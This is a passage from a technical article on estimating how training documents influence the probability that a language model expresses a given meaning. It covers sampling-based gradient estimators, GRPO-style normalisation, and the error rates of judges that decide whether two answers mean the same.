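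McCabe and colleagues then tested five models, with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets. They estimated entropy from counts in 5 to 100 samples and compared the estimates with a reference value computed from the probabilities of 100 samples. At the usual sample sizes, the count-based estimates were too low on average. With 10 samples, their mean squared error on HotpotQA was 0.09–0.68, depending on the model. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with up to 15 reference answers per question, it was 1.64–2.04, and a correction for unseen meanings reduced it to 0.69–0.83. The reference value also leaves out any meaning that the 100 samples missed, so the real shortfall is probably larger.

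Corrections of this kind estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all the meanings that have not appeared yet. The classic Good-Turing estimate is the fraction of samples whose meaning occurred exactly once. If seven of ten answers are Canberra, two are Sydney and one is Melbourne, the estimated missing mass is 0.1. McCabe and Huang (2026) explain in *SENECA* that the bias of this estimate is at most $1/n$, but its worst-case mean squared error is at least about $0.6/n$, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.25 with 10 samples and 0.08 with 100. Their method also uses an estimate of how many meanings remain unseen. In simulations with 10 samples from 72 known distributions, it had the lowest average error of the methods they compared whenever there were more categories than samples.

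Attribution is less exposed to this problem than entropy is. Entropy depends on every meaning, so each missing one distorts it. Attribution follows a single fixed class, and $k/n$ remains unbiased for that class even if twenty other meanings never appear. The danger is that the class itself doesn't appear, which happens with probability $(1-P)^n$:

| Samples | No hits if $P = 0.20$ | No hits if $P = 0.05$ | No hits if $P = 0.02$ |
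|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 90% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 82% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 28% | 60% |
| 50 | below 0.01% | 8% | 36% |
| 100 | below 0.01% | 0.6% | 13% |

### The score-function estimator

An influence score needs the gradient of $P$, sometimes along with its value. Deep-learning software normally computes gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through every step of a calculation, but this fails at the sampling step. For example, the model could pick its answer by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and naming Canberra if the number is below $P = 0.500$. If the number is 0.37 and a small change in the parameters raises $P$ to 0.501, the answer is still Canberra. The derivative of the sampled text is therefore zero, and so is the derivative of $k/n$, even though $P$ has changed. The judge can't be differentiated either, because it takes finished text and returns only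 a yes or a no.

The way around this is to differentiate the probabilities of the sampled strings instead of the strings themselves. Let $r(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is in the class and 0 if not. Then

$$\nabla P = \sum_s r(s)\,\nabla p(s) = \sum_s p(s)\,r(s)\,\nabla \log p(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s)\,\nabla \log p(s)\big],$$

where the middle step uses $\nabla p(s) = p(s)\,\nabla\log p(s)$ and the expectation is over answers drawn from the model. The class is fixed, so $r(s)$ does not depend on the parameters and nobody has to differentiate the judge. Its verdict is just a number that multiplies an ordinary fixed-string gradient. Averaging $r(s)\,\nabla\log p(s)$ over $n$ sampled answers therefore gives an unbiased estimate of $\nabla P$. This is the score-function estimator, which Davis and Recht trace to Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992.

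The raw estimator is noisy, and a cheap trick improves it. The probabilities of all answers sum to 1, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p(s)] = \nabla \sum_s p(s) = 0$. Subtracting a constant $b$, known as a baseline, from every verdict thus leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(s)-b)\,\nabla\log p(s)\big] = \nabla P.$$

Document A from the four-answer model, the encyclopedia entry, illustrates how the baseline affects the noise. It raises the log-probability of both Canberra strings by 0.5 and lowers that of both Sydney strings by 0.5. Without a baseline, a sampled Canberra answer gives 0.5 as the estimate of A's effect on $P$, and a Sydney answer gives 0. The average is 0.25, which is correct, but no single sample gives that value. With $b = 0.5$, a Canberra answer gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and a Sydney answer gives $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$, so the estimate has no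 noise.

Document B, the page of casual conversation, raises the log-probability of the two answers beginning with "It's" by 0.6 and lowers that of the other two by 0.4, but its true effect on $P$ is zero. For this document, the baseline only halves the variance per sample, from 0.12 to 0.06. Subtracting a constant from the verdicts can't remove the remaining noise, which comes from the wording of the sampled answers.

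### The procedure, step by step

1. Write a reference answer that defines the class, and draw $n$ complete answers from the model at temperature 1.
2. Have the judge compare each answer with the reference and record a verdict $r_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. Subtract from each verdict the average verdict of the other $n-1$ answers, $b_i = (k - r_i)/(n-1)$. This leave-one-out baseline is close to $P$ and does not depend on answer $i$, so it introduces no bias.
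4. Compute the gradient of each answer's log-probability, summed over all its tokens, and multiply it by $r_i - b_i$.
5. Average the $n$ weighted gradients to get $\hat g$, the estimate of $\nabla P$. Dividing it by $k/n$ gives an estimate of $\nabla\log P$, which ranks documents in the same order.
6. Put $\hat g$ into the influence formula in place of the measurement gradient, so that document $z$ gets the score $-\hat g^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$.

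The software can treat the weights as constants, add up the weighted log-probabilities and differentiate the total, so it does not need to store $n$ separate gradients. Step 6 then requires one multiplication by the inverse Hessian, however many answers are used to estimate $\hat g$.

Because the verdicts are all 0 or 1, the result has a simple form. Rearranging the average, much as Bay and Yearick (2026) do in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, gives

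$$\hat g = \frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{hit}} - \bar g_{\text{miss}}\big),$$

where $\bar g_{\text{hit}}$ is the average log-probability gradient of the hits and $\bar g_{\text{miss}}$ that of the other answers. The fraction in front is the same for every document. So a document ranks highly if it raises the log-probability of the sampled Canberra answers by more than that of the sampled answers that don't name Canberra. If all the answers are hits, or none are, there is nothing to compare and $\hat g$ is zero.

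### Averaging over the hits alone

The researcher can also ignore the misses and use $\bar g_{\text{hit}}$ alone. Each wording appears among the hits in proportion to its share, so the expected gradient of a single hit is the share-weighted average, which equals $\nabla\log P$. Averaging several hits does not change the expectation. So given at least one hit, $\bar g_{\text{hit}}$ is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla \log P$, and the researcher doesn't need to know $P$.

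The condition matters a little. *ANCORA* (2026) points out that if a researcher enters zero for batches without hits, the expected result is $\nabla\log P$ multiplied by the chance of at least one hit, $1-(1-P)^n$. With $P = 0.02$ and 100 samples, this factor is 0.87. The factor is the same for all documents, so it cannot change their ranking for one prompt, but in a pool of prompts it gives less weight to those where the meaning is rare. Davis and Recht avoid the factor by sampling until they have a chosen number of hits. The number of samples needed is then unpredictable, and ten hits take 500 samples on average when $P = 0.02$.

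*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests hit averaging on ImageNet classification, where the exact gradient is available. An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, so the log-probability of the correct one can be differentiated directly. The paper compares a network trained with this exact gradient to networks trained with gradients estimated from sampled labels. With enough samples, hit averaging closely tracked exact training. Training on estimates of $\nabla P$ failed to make progress from a low initial success rate, which shows how little a rarely successful prompt contributes when every prompt has a weight of 1.

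The same paper recommends subtracting the average gradient of all $n$ answers from $\bar g_{\text{hit}}$. That average has an expected value of zero, so the subtraction acts as a baseline. The result is $(1-k/n)(\bar g_{\text{hit}} - \bar g_{\text{miss}})$, which points in the same direction as the $\hat g$ of the procedure above. If the gradients of hits and misses are equally spread out, the subtraction multiplies the variance by roughly $1-P$. This removes about 95% of the variance for a meaning with $P = 0.95$ but only about 2% for one with $P = 0.02$, so a researcher studying a rare meaning can skip computing the gradients of the misses.

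### When the meaning is rare

Suppose the model names Canberra only 2% of the time. A researcher who draws 100 answers expects two that name Canberra, but the chance of getting none is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, and the chance of getting exactly one is about 27%. With only one such answer, the estimated gradient is essentially that of a single string, so the result is equivalent to a fixed-string measurement with a randomly chosen wording.

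Two hits are not much better than one. With the same wording shares and the same effects of document B on the two Canberra strings, B's correct score is zero. Its score averaged over two hits will be −0.4 in 36% of cases, 0.1 in 48% and 0.6 in 16%. Any of these could place B well away from its proper rank.

Uninformative batches are common in practice too. Bay and Yearick used recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems and calculated that a group of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong 44% of the time.

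**Drawing more samples** is the straightforward remedy. At $P = 0.02$, it takes 149 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one hit. The error of the average over hits shrinks with the square root of the number of hits. A researcher who wants about 50 hits must generate 2,500 answers and judge every distinct one, but needs to compute only about 50 gradients.

**Importance sampling** draws answers from a different distribution $q$, in which the meaning is more common, and weights each answer by $p(s)/q(s)$ to correct for the difference. A convenient $q$ is the same model with a hint added to the prompt. Suppose the model's real probabilities are 0.012 for "Canberra" and 0.008 for "It's Canberra", and the hint raises them to 0.80 and 0.10. The two strings then get weights of 0.015 and 0.08. With answers that don't express the meaning counted as zero, the expected average weight is 0.02, which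 equals $P$. The variance per sample is 47 times lower than with ordinary sampling, so 100 hinted answers estimate $P$ about as precisely as 4,700 ordinary ones.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the hint suppresses a wording. If "It's Canberra" has a probability of 0.0001 under the hinted prompt, 99% of batches of 100 will miss it, and the estimate of $P$ will typically be near 0.012, with no sign that anything is missing. When the string appears, it has a weight of 80. Long answers make the problem worse because the weight is a product over tokens. If the hint makes each of 50 tokens 10% more likely, the answer's weight changes by a factor of 117, and a few answers with large weights can dominate the estimate.

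**A different prompt** can make the meaning common. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) suggests how much this can affect the gradient signal. A model with about a billion parameters more than doubled its accuracy on school mathematics after 80 training steps when the prompt included three worked examples. With the question alone, it barely improved, and the results of two runs differed by a factor of seven. But without importance weights, attribution under a new prompt measures the class probability for that prompt rather than the original one, and a document that helps the model recognise Canberra after a hint may not help it produce the name unaided.

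Davis and Recht make the related point that training cannot make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. If the model practically never expresses a meaning in reply to the original prompt, a larger batch of ordinary samples won't help, so the researcher has to supply relevant answers some other way.

### How much of the noise is wording?

Documents A and B illustrate two sources of variation in the sampled gradients. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, separate them for a general model. Let $g$ be the log-probability gradient of a sampled answer, let $m$ run over the meanings the model can express, and let $P_m$ be the probability of each. Writing $\operatorname{Var}$ for the variance summed over all parameters, the total is

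$$\operatorname{Var}(g) = \sum_m P_m \operatorname{Var}(g \mid m) + \sum_m P_m\,\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[g \mid m] \big\rVert^2.$$

The last term is a variance between meanings because the overall average of $g$ is zero. The average gradient within a meaning is $\nabla\log P_m$, so the between-meaning part reflects differences in how the parameters affect each meaning's probability, while the within-meaning part comes from wording. Document A's effect varies only between meanings, since it is 0.5 on every Canberra answer and −0.5 on every Sydney answer. Document B's effect varies only within meanings.

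The within-meaning variance of the target class determines how many hits a researcher needs, because the average over $k$ hits has that variance divided by $k$. Semantic entropy can't predict the within-meaning variance. A model that always names Canberra, but in a thousand different ways, has a semantic entropy of zero and may have a large within-meaning variance.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts the variance of the gradients used in training. The rank correlation across prompts was 0.41 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.17 on the harder OlympiadBench. Two measures based on distances between answers in an embedding space reached 0.58 and 0.61 on the first set, but only 0.14 and 0.15 on OlympiadBench. These correlations are with the total variance, after weighting by reward, so they don't show how much of it is due to wording. For attribution, it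 is better to measure the noise directly by splitting the samples into two halves, computing influence scores from each, and checking whether the same documents rank highest.

### What reinforcement-learning software changes

Reinforcement learning for language models uses the same weighted gradients, so its software is an obvious way to compute them. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them with a checker. It then subtracts the group's mean score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and divides each answer's contribution by its length. These steps are designed for training, and they have quite different consequences for attribution.

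Subtracting the group mean is almost harmless. The mean includes the answer's own score, so a hit raises the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from it. Since

$$r_i - \frac{k}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,(r_i - b_i),$$

the expected gradient shrinks by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.875 for a group of 8 and 0.99 for a group of 100. Bay and Yearick regard this as a constant that the learning rate absorbs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, treat it as a real bias, because in their multi-turn training the number of valid answers varies from group to group. Both are right about their own setting. In attribution the factor cancels for a single prompt, and it matters in a pool only if some prompts have fewer usable samples than others. Multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ removes it.

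Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. For large groups, the weight on $\nabla P$ becomes $1/\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is 2 at $P = 0.5$ and 4.6 at both 0.05 and 0.95. Davis and Recht show that this amounts to measuring $2\arcsin\sqrt{P}$ instead of $P$. Bay and Yearick estimate that on their mathematics problems it raises the share of the gradient that comes from very easy and very hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. The weight also depends on the group size. With eight answers and $P = 0.05$, the expected gradient is only 54% of the large-group value, because so many groups contain no hit. Dividing by the standard deviation matters only to a researcher who pools prompts, as does the choice between $P$ and $\log P$.

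Dividing by length is more serious, because it changes the direction of the gradient even for one prompt. Suppose "Canberra" takes two tokens and "It's Canberra" four, including the token that ends the answer. In the four-answer model, the two strings contribute −0.24 and 0.24 to document B's score, so the score is zero. Dividing by length gives the shorter string more relative weight. The contributions become −0.12 and 0.06, and the score becomes −0.06. Subtracting a baseline now also changes the expected value of the estimate, because gradients divided by length no longer average to zero over the model's answers.

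Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified the same effect in training, where it favours short correct answers and penalises long wrong ones too little. They also found division by length in every popular open-source implementation they examined of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it. Their corrected version of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, drops both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, which makes it the better starting point for attribution.

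*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* found that these details made little practical difference. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, compared with 0.526 for the standard algorithm, and the gap was about as large as the difference between runs. But that experiment measured a model's accuracy after many updates on many prompts. Attribution ranks documents by the gradient itself, often for one prompt, so an error in the gradient's direction directly affects the scores.

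Sampling settings cause a similar problem. Chatbots often run at a temperature below 1 or with top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. Both settings change the distribution that the samples come from. If a researcher samples at temperature 0.5 but computes gradients at temperature 1, the wording shares of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 (treating each answer as a single choice), and document B's score becomes −0.09 instead of 0. A researcher can study the model at the lower temperature, but must then compute the log-probabilities at that temperature too. Top-p sampling can also exclude a rare wording completely, and reweighting the samples cannot recover it.

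### EMPO and the reward for common meanings

EMPO (entropy minimized policy optimization), the training algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, rewards each answer by the fraction of sampled answers that share its meaning. For each free-form question, it samples 12 answers, and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model groups together those whose final answers imply each other. EMPO then applies GRPO's update. It skips questions with very high or very low semantic entropy, partly to avoid reinforcing confident mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, EMPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 32.1% to 50.1% without reference answers. GRPO with reference answers reached 54.5%.

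EMPO's gradient would nevertheless be a poor measurement gradient for one meaning. Leaving aside the normalisation, an answer with meaning $m$ receives a reward of about $P_m$, so the expected update is

$$\sum_m P_m \nabla P_m = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_m P_m^2.$$

This rewards the model for concentrating its probability on whichever meanings are already common. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by deriving the policy that EMPO's reward favours. In the four-answer model, Canberra and Sydney each have a probability of 0.5, and raising one lowers the other by the same amount, so the two terms cancel and the gradient is zero. Document A would therefore get a score of zero, even though it strongly promotes Canberra. If Sydney were more common, the score would be negative.

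Whether training on this reward helps therefore depends on whether the common answer tends to be correct. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhang, Shi and colleagues found that EMPO reached 57.4% accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, while GRPO with reference answers reached 66.2%. For attribution, we can replace the group share with a score of 1 if the answer belongs to the fixed class and 0 otherwise. If we also remove GRPO's divisions and use leave-one-out baselines, the update is the estimate $\hat g$ of $\nabla P$.

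## How reliable are judgements that two completions mean the same?

The estimates above assumed an equivalence judge that makes no mistakes, but real judges make errors that carry over into the influence scores. Most of the evidence on how often judges err comes from research on semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's probability is spread over meanings.

### Clustering by entailment in both directions

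*Semantic Uncertainty* tests equivalence by bidirectional entailment, which counts two answers as meaning the same if each can be inferred from the other. Its algorithm uses this test to sort a batch of sampled answers into clusters.

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and the first member of an existing cluster, and put the question in front of both for context.
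3. Ask a classifier whether the old text entails the new one, and then whether the new one entails the old.
4. If both verdicts are "entailment", add the answer to that cluster. Otherwise try the next cluster.
5. If the answer fits no cluster, start a new one with it.

The classifier was DeBERTa-large, a network with 1.5 billion parameters that labels pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) kept the algorithm but used GPT-3.5 instead for sentence-length answers, because its labels agreed well with human raters' labels.

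Comparing each new answer with only one member of each cluster reduces the number of comparisons. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but if all ten mean the same, nine comparisons are enough. The shortcut relies on transitivity: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A classifier's judgements are not always transitive, even if sameness of meaning is. *Semantic Uncertainty* notes that its classifier sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers.

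When answers are grouped by meaning, the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a rule for comparing dates that treats a missing month or day as matching anything. Under this rule, "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which don't match each other. All three answers end up in one cluster if "2000" comes first, but 2 February gets its own cluster if 1 January comes first.

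In practice the order may matter little on average. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, clustered sampled computer programs with this kind of algorithm and reshuffled the samples ten times. Their measure of how well the resulting uncertainty scores separated correct programs from incorrect ones typically varied by 2 to 4 percentage points between shuffles. But that measure averages over hundreds of problems, and attribution often concerns a single prompt.

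### Comparing every answer with one reference

Attribution can avoid clustering, because a reference answer already defines the class. Chejarla points out that comparing each sample with one fixed answer doesn't require transitivity. The judgement on a string then doesn't depend on the order of the samples or on which other strings were sampled. A hundred distinct answers need only a hundred comparisons, while clustering them could take up to 4,950. Farquhar and colleagues use such a check to grade answers as right or wrong, giving GPT-4 the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and asking whether the two answers mean the same.

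The result now depends on how the experimenter words the reference. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some of a model's answers date the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. Their algorithm put these in different clusters because a year does not entail a specific date. A strict two-way test against the reference "1998" would also reject the fuller answer, although most people would count it as saying the same thing and more. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by accepting any date in the right year when the reference gives only a year.

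The judge also has to stay the same when the model changes. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, train five adapters (small sets of extra weights added to one model) and use the adapted models to judge which of their own answers are equivalent. This is a reasonable way to measure one system's uncertainty, but in an attribution experiment, retraining the model would also retrain the judge and so change which completions count as having the same meaning.

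### What audits of the judges found

*Semantic Uncertainty* compares its classifier with hand labels for 300 generations from each of two datasets. Agreement was 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% (95.3% in an appendix) on CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage. Agreement fell to 61% on 100 labelled verdicts at a sampling temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical strings of words. An audit is therefore informative about an experiment only if it uses answers sampled the same way, which for attribution usually means at temperature 1.

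Lamb and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 100 questions from an 8-billion-parameter model and clustered them with a larger version of DeBERTa. Claude 4.5 then judged whether the answers in each cluster shared one meaning and whether different clusters had different meanings, and people reviewed its labels. The estimated clustering accuracy was 94%, which may be slightly too high because reviewers tend to accept labels they are shown. Most of the errors were refusals that the classifier split into several clusters because they were worded differently. Such splits distort semantic entropy. They do no harm when the class under study is "Canberra", since no refusal belongs to it, but they would matter a great deal to a researcher studying why a model declines to answer.

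A third audit covered only pairs that a classifier had accepted as having the same meaning, so it could not measure how often the classifier wrongly rejected pairs. Chejarla drew 200 accepted pairs at random and found 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16, or 8%, clearly wrong. Ten of the wrong ones were pairs of short, distinct names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi". This is worrying for questions like the one about Australia's capital, where the right and wrong answers are both short names. But the classifier was small, and only one person did the labelling.

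The 8% is a share of accepted pairs, so it isn't comparable with the agreement rates in the other two audits. Chejarla's classifier accepted 9,812 of about 297,000 pairs. If 8% of those were wrong, there were about 785 wrong acceptances, or less than 0.3% of all the pairs. When wrong answers far outnumber right ones, a judge can reject nearly all the wrong ones and still have many among those it accepts.

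Some errors are systematic. Lamb and colleagues found that entailment classifiers often fail to match "20" with "twenty", and sometimes match dates a day apart, such as 20 December 1988 and 19/12/1988. Lamb and colleagues convert numbers to digits and dates to a standard format before clustering, and any attribution experiment with numerical answers should do the same.

### String rules, embeddings, language models and execution

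For short answers, crude string rules are competitive. *Semantic Uncertainty* counts an answer as correct if it shares a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. This rule agreed with human graders on 96% of 200 TriviaQA answers and 89% of 200 CoQA answers. When Chejarla replaced exact matching that ignored case, punctuation and articles with the small entailment classifier, the methods that rely on agreement between answers became slightly worse at detecting errors on both short-answer tasks.

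But string rules can fail in obvious ways. A rule based on shared words would accept "Not Canberra" as a match for "Canberra". It also fails on long answers, because a sentence shares too small a fraction of its words with a one-word reference, so Farquhar and colleagues switched to GPT-4 for grading sentences. On TriviaQA answers, Lamb and colleagues compared a combination of string rules with a test of two-way entailment against the reference. The two methods agreed on 91% of answers, so the choice of method could change about nine verdicts in a batch of 100 samples.

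Equivalence can also be judged with embeddings. A network turns each answer into a vector, and two answers count as equivalent if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Manchingal and colleagues computed semantic entropy from entailment clusters and from embedding clusters, and tested how well each predicted a 9-billion-parameter model's errors. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entailment did better on questions with a supporting passage (0.71 against 0.65 on CoQA, 0.81 against 0.74 on TriviaQA), and the two tied on TriviaQA without the passage. On two multiple-choice tests, entailment scored about 0.53, while embeddings reached 0.63 and 0.67. These scores are weak evidence about which method judges meaning better, because they depend on more than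 how equivalence is judged and because the embeddings had a favourable similarity threshold.

The clearest failure of entailment classifiers is on computer code. Bouchard and colleagues sampled solutions to 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL from five models. DeBERTa put nearly all the programs for a problem into one cluster, whether or not they did the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore predicted errors little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53 on Python for four of the five models. Replacing DeBERTa with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was asked whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs, raised the AUROC to between 0.83 and 0.86 for all five.

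The language-model judge also makes mistakes, mostly in the other direction. When Bouchard and colleagues ran the programs, 93 to 97% of the judge's verdicts that two programs were equivalent proved correct. But it wrongly separated 10 to 18% of the Python programs from others that behaved identically, and for SQL the upper bound on this error was 42 to 45%. They consider this tolerable because the errors make a model look more uncertain than it is and did not hurt error detection. The errors matter more for attribution if the judge separates programs by coding style. For example, if it often classifies a recursive function as different from an equivalent loop, training documents that teach recursion will lose credit for correct programs.

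The most direct way to test whether two programs are equivalent is to run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. No procedure can decide equivalence for all programs and all inputs, so the reliability of the verdict depends on the inputs chosen. Bouchard and colleagues add that execution needs a safe environment, and that tests written by a language model may overlook the same cases as its solutions. Execution also suits attribution because deterministic programs get the same verdict every time, which keeps the class of equivalent completions fixed.

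### Errors that only rescale the scores

How do these errors affect influence scores? Let $P$ be the true class probability, $a$ the false-accept rate (the chance that the judge accepts an answer from outside the class) and $b$ the false-reject rate (the chance that it rejects an answer from inside). The probability that the judge accepts a sampled answer is then

$$Q = (1-b)P + a(1-P) = a + (1-a-b)P.$$

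If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every answer, whatever its wording, they are constants that no training document can change. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla Q = (1-a-b)\,\nabla P.$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.10$, every document's score is 0.85 times what it should be, but the ranking of the documents and the sign of each score are still correct. If a judge accepts everything, as DeBERTa nearly does with code, then $a = 1$, $b = 0$, and the gradient is zero.

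Uniform errors do harm by adding noise, especially for rare meanings. Suppose the model names Canberra 1% of the time, and the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one. Among 1,000 samples, it will accept about 10 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers are correct. The wrong ones do not bias the estimate of $\nabla P$, but their gradients add to its variance. If the gradients of right and wrong answers are about equally large, matching the precision of a perfect judge takes roughly six times as many samples. False rejections do much less harm. A judge that rejects half the correct answers at random and never accepts a wrong one only doubles the number of samples needed.

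Averaging the gradients of the accepted answers estimates $\nabla\log P$ when the judge is perfect, but with an imperfect judge it estimates $\nabla\log Q$, which is a different multiple of $\nabla P$. In the same example, $Q$ is 0.0595, and $\nabla\log Q$ is about $16\,\nabla P$, whereas $\nabla\log P$ would be $100\,\nabla P$. For one prompt this constant is also harmless, but in a pool of prompts it greatly reduces the weight of the rare meaning.

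A researcher who knows the false-accept rate $a$ and the false-reject rate $b$ can calculate the class probability as $P = (Q-a)/(1-a-b)$, where $Q$ is the probability that a completion is judged to have the meaning. When $P$ is small, a slight error in $a$ can change the result substantially. For example, if $P$ is 0.01 and the false-accept rate is 5%, a researcher who believes the rate is 4% will get a corrected value of about 0.02, twice the true one.

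### Errors that depend on the wording

Judges rarely make uniform errors, and an uneven error can change the ranking. Take the four-answer model again, with "Canberra" at 0.30 and "It's Canberra" at 0.20, and suppose the judge accepts the second wording only half the time. The measured value is $Q = 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.40$. Document B, the page of casual conversation, lowers the log-probability of "Canberra" by 0.4 and raises that of "It's Canberra" by 0.6. Its effect on $\log Q$ is

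$$\frac{0.30 \times (-0.4) + 0.10 \times 0.6}{0.40} = -0.15,$$

although its effect on the class probability is zero.

To see where this comes from, suppose the judge never accepts a wrong answer. Then $Q = (1-b)P$, where $b$ is now the false-reject rate averaged over the wordings according to their shares, and

$$\log Q = \log P + \log(1-b).$$

A document can change the second term by changing how the model phrases its answers. Document B shifts probability towards the wording that the judge often rejects, so $b$ rises and the measured value falls. Document A, the encyclopedia entry, raises the probability of both wordings in the same proportion, so it does not change $b$.

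The table shows the effects of both documents on the log of the measured value under different judges.

| What the judge gets wrong | Measured value | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rejects 20% of Canberra answers, whatever the wording | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rejects half the "It's Canberra" answers | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| Rejects every "It's Canberra" answer | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
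| Accepts half the "It's Sydney" answers | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The second and third judges reject the same number of correct answers, so they would score equally in an audit that reports only overall accuracy, but only the third gives document B a wrong score. The fourth recognises only one wording, so its measurement is the same as a fixed-string measurement of "Canberra".

The audits suggest where such errors will occur. If the correct answer to a question is 20 and the judge doesn't accept "twenty", documents that spell out numbers will appear to make the correct answer less likely. If the judge treats "kiwi" and "kiwano" as the same, pages about kiwis will get credit for teaching the model about kiwanos.

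Retraining doesn't expose this kind of bias if the experimenter measures the retrained models with the same judge. Adding document B to the training data would lower the measured value, as its score of −0.15 predicts, so the prediction would count as a success under the linear datamodeling score.

### Graded verdicts

A judge can give a score between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's probability of entailment, instead of a yes or no, because the score-function estimator works with any fixed number $r(s)$ attached to an answer $s$. The measurement is then the expected score, $\sum_s p(s)\,r(s)$. This equals the class probability only if the scores are 1 inside the class and 0 outside, but it can rank documents correctly even when the two differ. For example, a judge that gives every right answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.3 behaves like a yes-or-no judge that rejects each right answer with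 probability $b = 0.1$ and accepts each wrong answer with probability $a = 0.3$.

Graded scores help when a yes-or-no cut-off discards information. On code, where clustering with DeBERTa had failed, Bouchard and colleagues also tried the classifier's raw probability that two programs do not contradict each other, which reached an AUROC of about 0.70 on Python. But yes-or-no verdicts from the language-model judge did better in 12 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, so using a better judge helped more than using graded scores.

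The choice of score also affects the attribution. "I don't know" doesn't contradict "Canberra", so a non-contradiction score may give it partial credit. The earlier model answers Canberra, Sydney and "I don't know" with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose the judge scores these answers 1, 0 and 0.5. The quiz page raises the log class probability of Canberra by 0.2 and lowers the log-probability of "I don't know" by 0.8. Its effect under the graded score is $0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times (-0.8) = 0$, because the gain on Canberra cancels the loss of partial credit for "I don't know".

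Repeating the judgement is another way to get a graded verdict. Language-model judges can give different verdicts on the same text, so the result depends on chance if the experimenter stores only one verdict per string. If a judge accepts "It's Canberra" half the time, a single stored verdict would give document B an effect of either 0 or −0.4. Averaging many verdicts gives −0.15, which is reproducible but still biased.

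### Long answers

Two paragraphs rarely mean exactly the same. Farquhar and colleagues found this with biographies written by GPT-4. When they regenerated a sentence, the new one might describe the person's profession where the old one had described family. Neither sentence then entailed the other, even if the model had little uncertainty about any of the facts. An attribution study that requires a whole paragraph to match a reference will therefore rarely find a match.

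The alternative is to define the class by a claim and include any answer that entails it, whatever else the answer says. This one-way test accepts "Canberra, which was chosen as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne", which entails that Canberra is the capital. A two-way test would reject that answer, because Canberra being the capital doesn't entail that it was chosen as a compromise. The one-way test also resolves the BSkyB case, because an answer that gives 1 October 1998 entails that the launch was in 1998.

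If a class is defined by a claim, a sampled answer should have to entail that claim to be included. Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule for the biographies, counting two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They chose it because DeBERTa tends to miss some entailments. With "Canberra" as the reference, this rule would also admit "a city in Australia", which follows from the reference.

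One paragraph can contain dozens of claims, so classes defined by claims overlap and their probabilities no longer sum to 1. These probabilities also depend on the length of the answer. Suppose a model mentions that Canberra was founded in 1913 in 10% of its short answers and 60% of its long ones, and that 30% of its answers are long. The claim then has a probability of 0.25. A training document that raises the share of long answers to 50% raises the claim's probability to 0.35, even if the document never mentions Canberra. The document does change how often the model makes the claim, but this result would mislead a researcher looking for the source of the fact.

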